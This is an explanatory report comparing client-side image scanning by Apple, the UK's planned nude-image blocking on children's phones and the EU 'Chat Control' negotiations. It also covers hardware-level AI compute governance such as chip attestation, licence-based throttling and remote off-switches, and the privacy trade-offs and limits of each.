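Supporters of client-side scanning compare it with the scanning that companies already do on their servers. Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials in British intelligence and cyber security, defended it in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, which they said did not represent government policy. They want child-safety organisations in different countries to maintain one consistent list of images to scan for, with public cryptographic guarantees and private audits. They accept that offenders who swap images might use modified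 apps that skip the check. But a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable protection on her own phone.

They also describe a check in which a language model on the phone would look for signs of grooming in a conversation, warn the potential victim and suggest that she report it. Nobody else would see the messages unless she chose to report them.

Apple announced a similar tool in 2021 alongside its photo plan. If a parent switched it on, the Messages app would warn a child before she opened or sent a sexually explicit picture. If she was under 13 and went ahead after a second warning, her parents could receive a notice, but not the picture. The table compares these designs with scanning on a server.

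| | Scanning on a company's servers | Apple's photo check | Apple's Messages warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software checks | Any file the company can read | Photos on their way to iCloud Photos | Pictures a child sends or receives in Messages |
| What the check sends from the device | Nothing extra, as the company already has the file | An encrypted voucher with each photo, readable only after 30 matches | At most a notice to the parents of a child under 13 |
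| Who decides what to look for | The company, often with lists from child-safety organisations | Organisations in at least two countries | Apple, which trains the software |
| How it could grow | New lists or new kinds of content | New hashes, a lower threshold, or every file on the phone | Other kinds of picture, adult accounts, or reports to the authorities |

The supporters are right that Apple would have learned less from its photo check than a company learns from scanning files on its servers. Server scanning requires access to every file, while Apple would have learned nothing from its check if an account had 29 matches. But such a check protects privacy less if the company can open the files anyway. In 2021 Apple still held the keys to iCloud photos, so the check would have protected users much more if Apple had given up those keys at the same time.

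Abelson and colleagues respond that people choose what they put on a server, whereas a scanner on the phone can reach files they never meant to share. That objection applies most to a scanner that is built into the operating system and checks everything. It applies less to a warning that stays on the phone, because to misuse it a government would have to change both what the software looks for and what it does with the result.

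### Nudity warnings and Britain's plan to block nude images

Later in 2021, Apple released a revised version of the Messages warnings that did not notify parents. In June 2026 it added automatic image filtering to its parental controls (Cooper, 2026).

No known published study has measured whether the warnings reduce the number of nude pictures that children send, or the blackmail that can follow. This is partly because of the privacy design. In the 2021 version, Apple did not learn when a warning appeared or what the child did next, so it could not count the pictures that children decided not to send. Researchers could still learn something by recruiting willing families and randomly assigning the warnings.

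The British government has decided not to rely on voluntary warnings. Snow (2026) reports in *UK plans to jail tech execs if kids keep seeing nudes* that in June 2026 it was considering criminal liability for technology executives whose companies failed to stop children from seeing nude images. In September it said it would legislate to make Apple and Google block such images on children's devices. Tech Times UK's *UK To Force Apple and Google To Stop Kids Viewing Explicit Images* (2026) describes protections that would stop under-18s from taking, sharing or viewing them. Qureshi (2026) reports in *New UK Law to Force Apple, Google to Block Nude Images* that the requirement would apply across operating systems and apps.

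Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it means scanning. A block can work entirely on the phone, without sending information to Apple, Google or the police. But it would check every picture on a child's phone, including those in encrypted apps, and would need a way to identify users under 18. Depending on how the law defines a child's device, adults may have to prove their age to avoid the filter.

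A compulsory filter would also make mistakes. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* raised this concern about Apple's 2021 warnings, since image-recognition software often has a high false-alarm rate. If a teenager sees 200 pictures a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in 200, she loses one harmless picture every day. A warning lets her look anyway, but a compulsory block may not.

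Unlike Apple's photo check, the filter could catch newly generated images, because it recognises nudity in general instead of comparing pictures with a list. A boy who used a nudification app on his own phone might be unable to see the result. The filter would not stop an adult offender, or a boy using a computer that the law did not cover.

### The EU proposal on detecting abuse material

The European Union has moved in the other direction on encrypted messages. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", included scanning encrypted content. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its position. Critics quoted by Tsai said the new text still pressured companies by rewarding or penalising them depending on whether they scanned "voluntarily".

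Negotiators have provisionally excluded all end-to-end encrypted content from scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), published by the anoni.net community. That leaves only messages that companies can already read. An interim law permits companies to scan these, and in July 2026 the EU extended that law until 3 April 2028, Euronews reported in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

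EU institutions disagree about whom companies may scan. In June the Council and Parliament were arguing over whether services could voluntarily check all users or should have to check only suspects, according to negotiating documents published with *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Parliament wants detection to target particular users with a judge's approval. The Council and Commission object, and *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiating team.

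They also have to decide whether companies may look for new abuse images and grooming, or only for known images. This matters most for newly generated material, which isn't on any list. Finding new images requires software that classifies what a picture shows, and this produces more errors than matching hashes.

Breyer (2026), a prominent campaigner against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Their appeal came before governments were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. That day, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still unresolved. Negotiators plan to meet on 8 December. If they keep the exclusion, the law will not require WhatsApp or Signal to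 scan messages on people's phones.

### Chips that report or limit what they run

Some researchers want to put controls below the operating system, in the chips that train and run AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to being usable. The mechanisms include changes to the chips, location checks, export controls and inspections of data centres.

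One proposal relies on attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of the software it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report that outsiders can verify. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, can already do this, and cloud companies use the feature to protect customers' data. A regulator could use a stronger version to check that a company was hosting an approved model.

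According to *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, an attestation report can establish that a particular model used a particular amount of computing, but not that the result was harmful. If the same approved model translated a recipe and wrote a threatening letter, the two reports might look alike.

Other designs would limit large workloads. A chip could count its operations and stop at a maximum, or need a regularly renewed licence. In one scheme, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1 per cent of normal speed. Another would put thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip, any of which could disable part of it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. However, researchers have not shown that such small blocks could withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip.

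These controls could apply to large-scale training and hosting, which need many processors in a data centre. Cloud companies already know how much computing each customer buys. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their work.

On-chip operation counters and remote off-switches still need research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that the enforcement proposals are still mostly policy ideas, not designs engineers could build. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

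How much privacy customers lose depends on what the reports contain. A total number of operations reveals little about a customer, while a log of each model and task could expose a company's research. Whoever issues the licences would also gain considerable power. Gomes, who supports hardware controls, acknowledges that governments could use them to watch lawful research, hurt competitors or cut off computing for political reasons. He wants several parties to approve any shutdown, public logs that nobody can secretly alter, and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Countries that import chips may still refuse to give a foreign government the power to shut them off.

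### Why these chips would miss home computers

Most of the proposals set a threshold so high that it covers only very large projects. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Fine-tuning usually needs less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, and the add-ons behind many fake nudes need far less. A much lower threshold would also cover students, small businesses and video-game players.

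The controls could in principle extend to phones and laptops, and Ansari notes that one existing processor design might help monitor AI models on them. But software cannot add a secure key or a tamper-resistant counter to a chip that lacks them, so the controls would not cover most devices already sold. Similar security features in ordinary processors have also repeatedly had flaws.

Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, when governments accepted old equipment for some years but required new products to meet stricter standards. The comparison is reasonable for the most powerful models, because developers keep buying newer chips and the old ones gradually matter less. It fits fake nudes poorly, because someone who already has an image generator and a laptop that can run it can keep making them without buying a new chip for as long as the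 laptop works.
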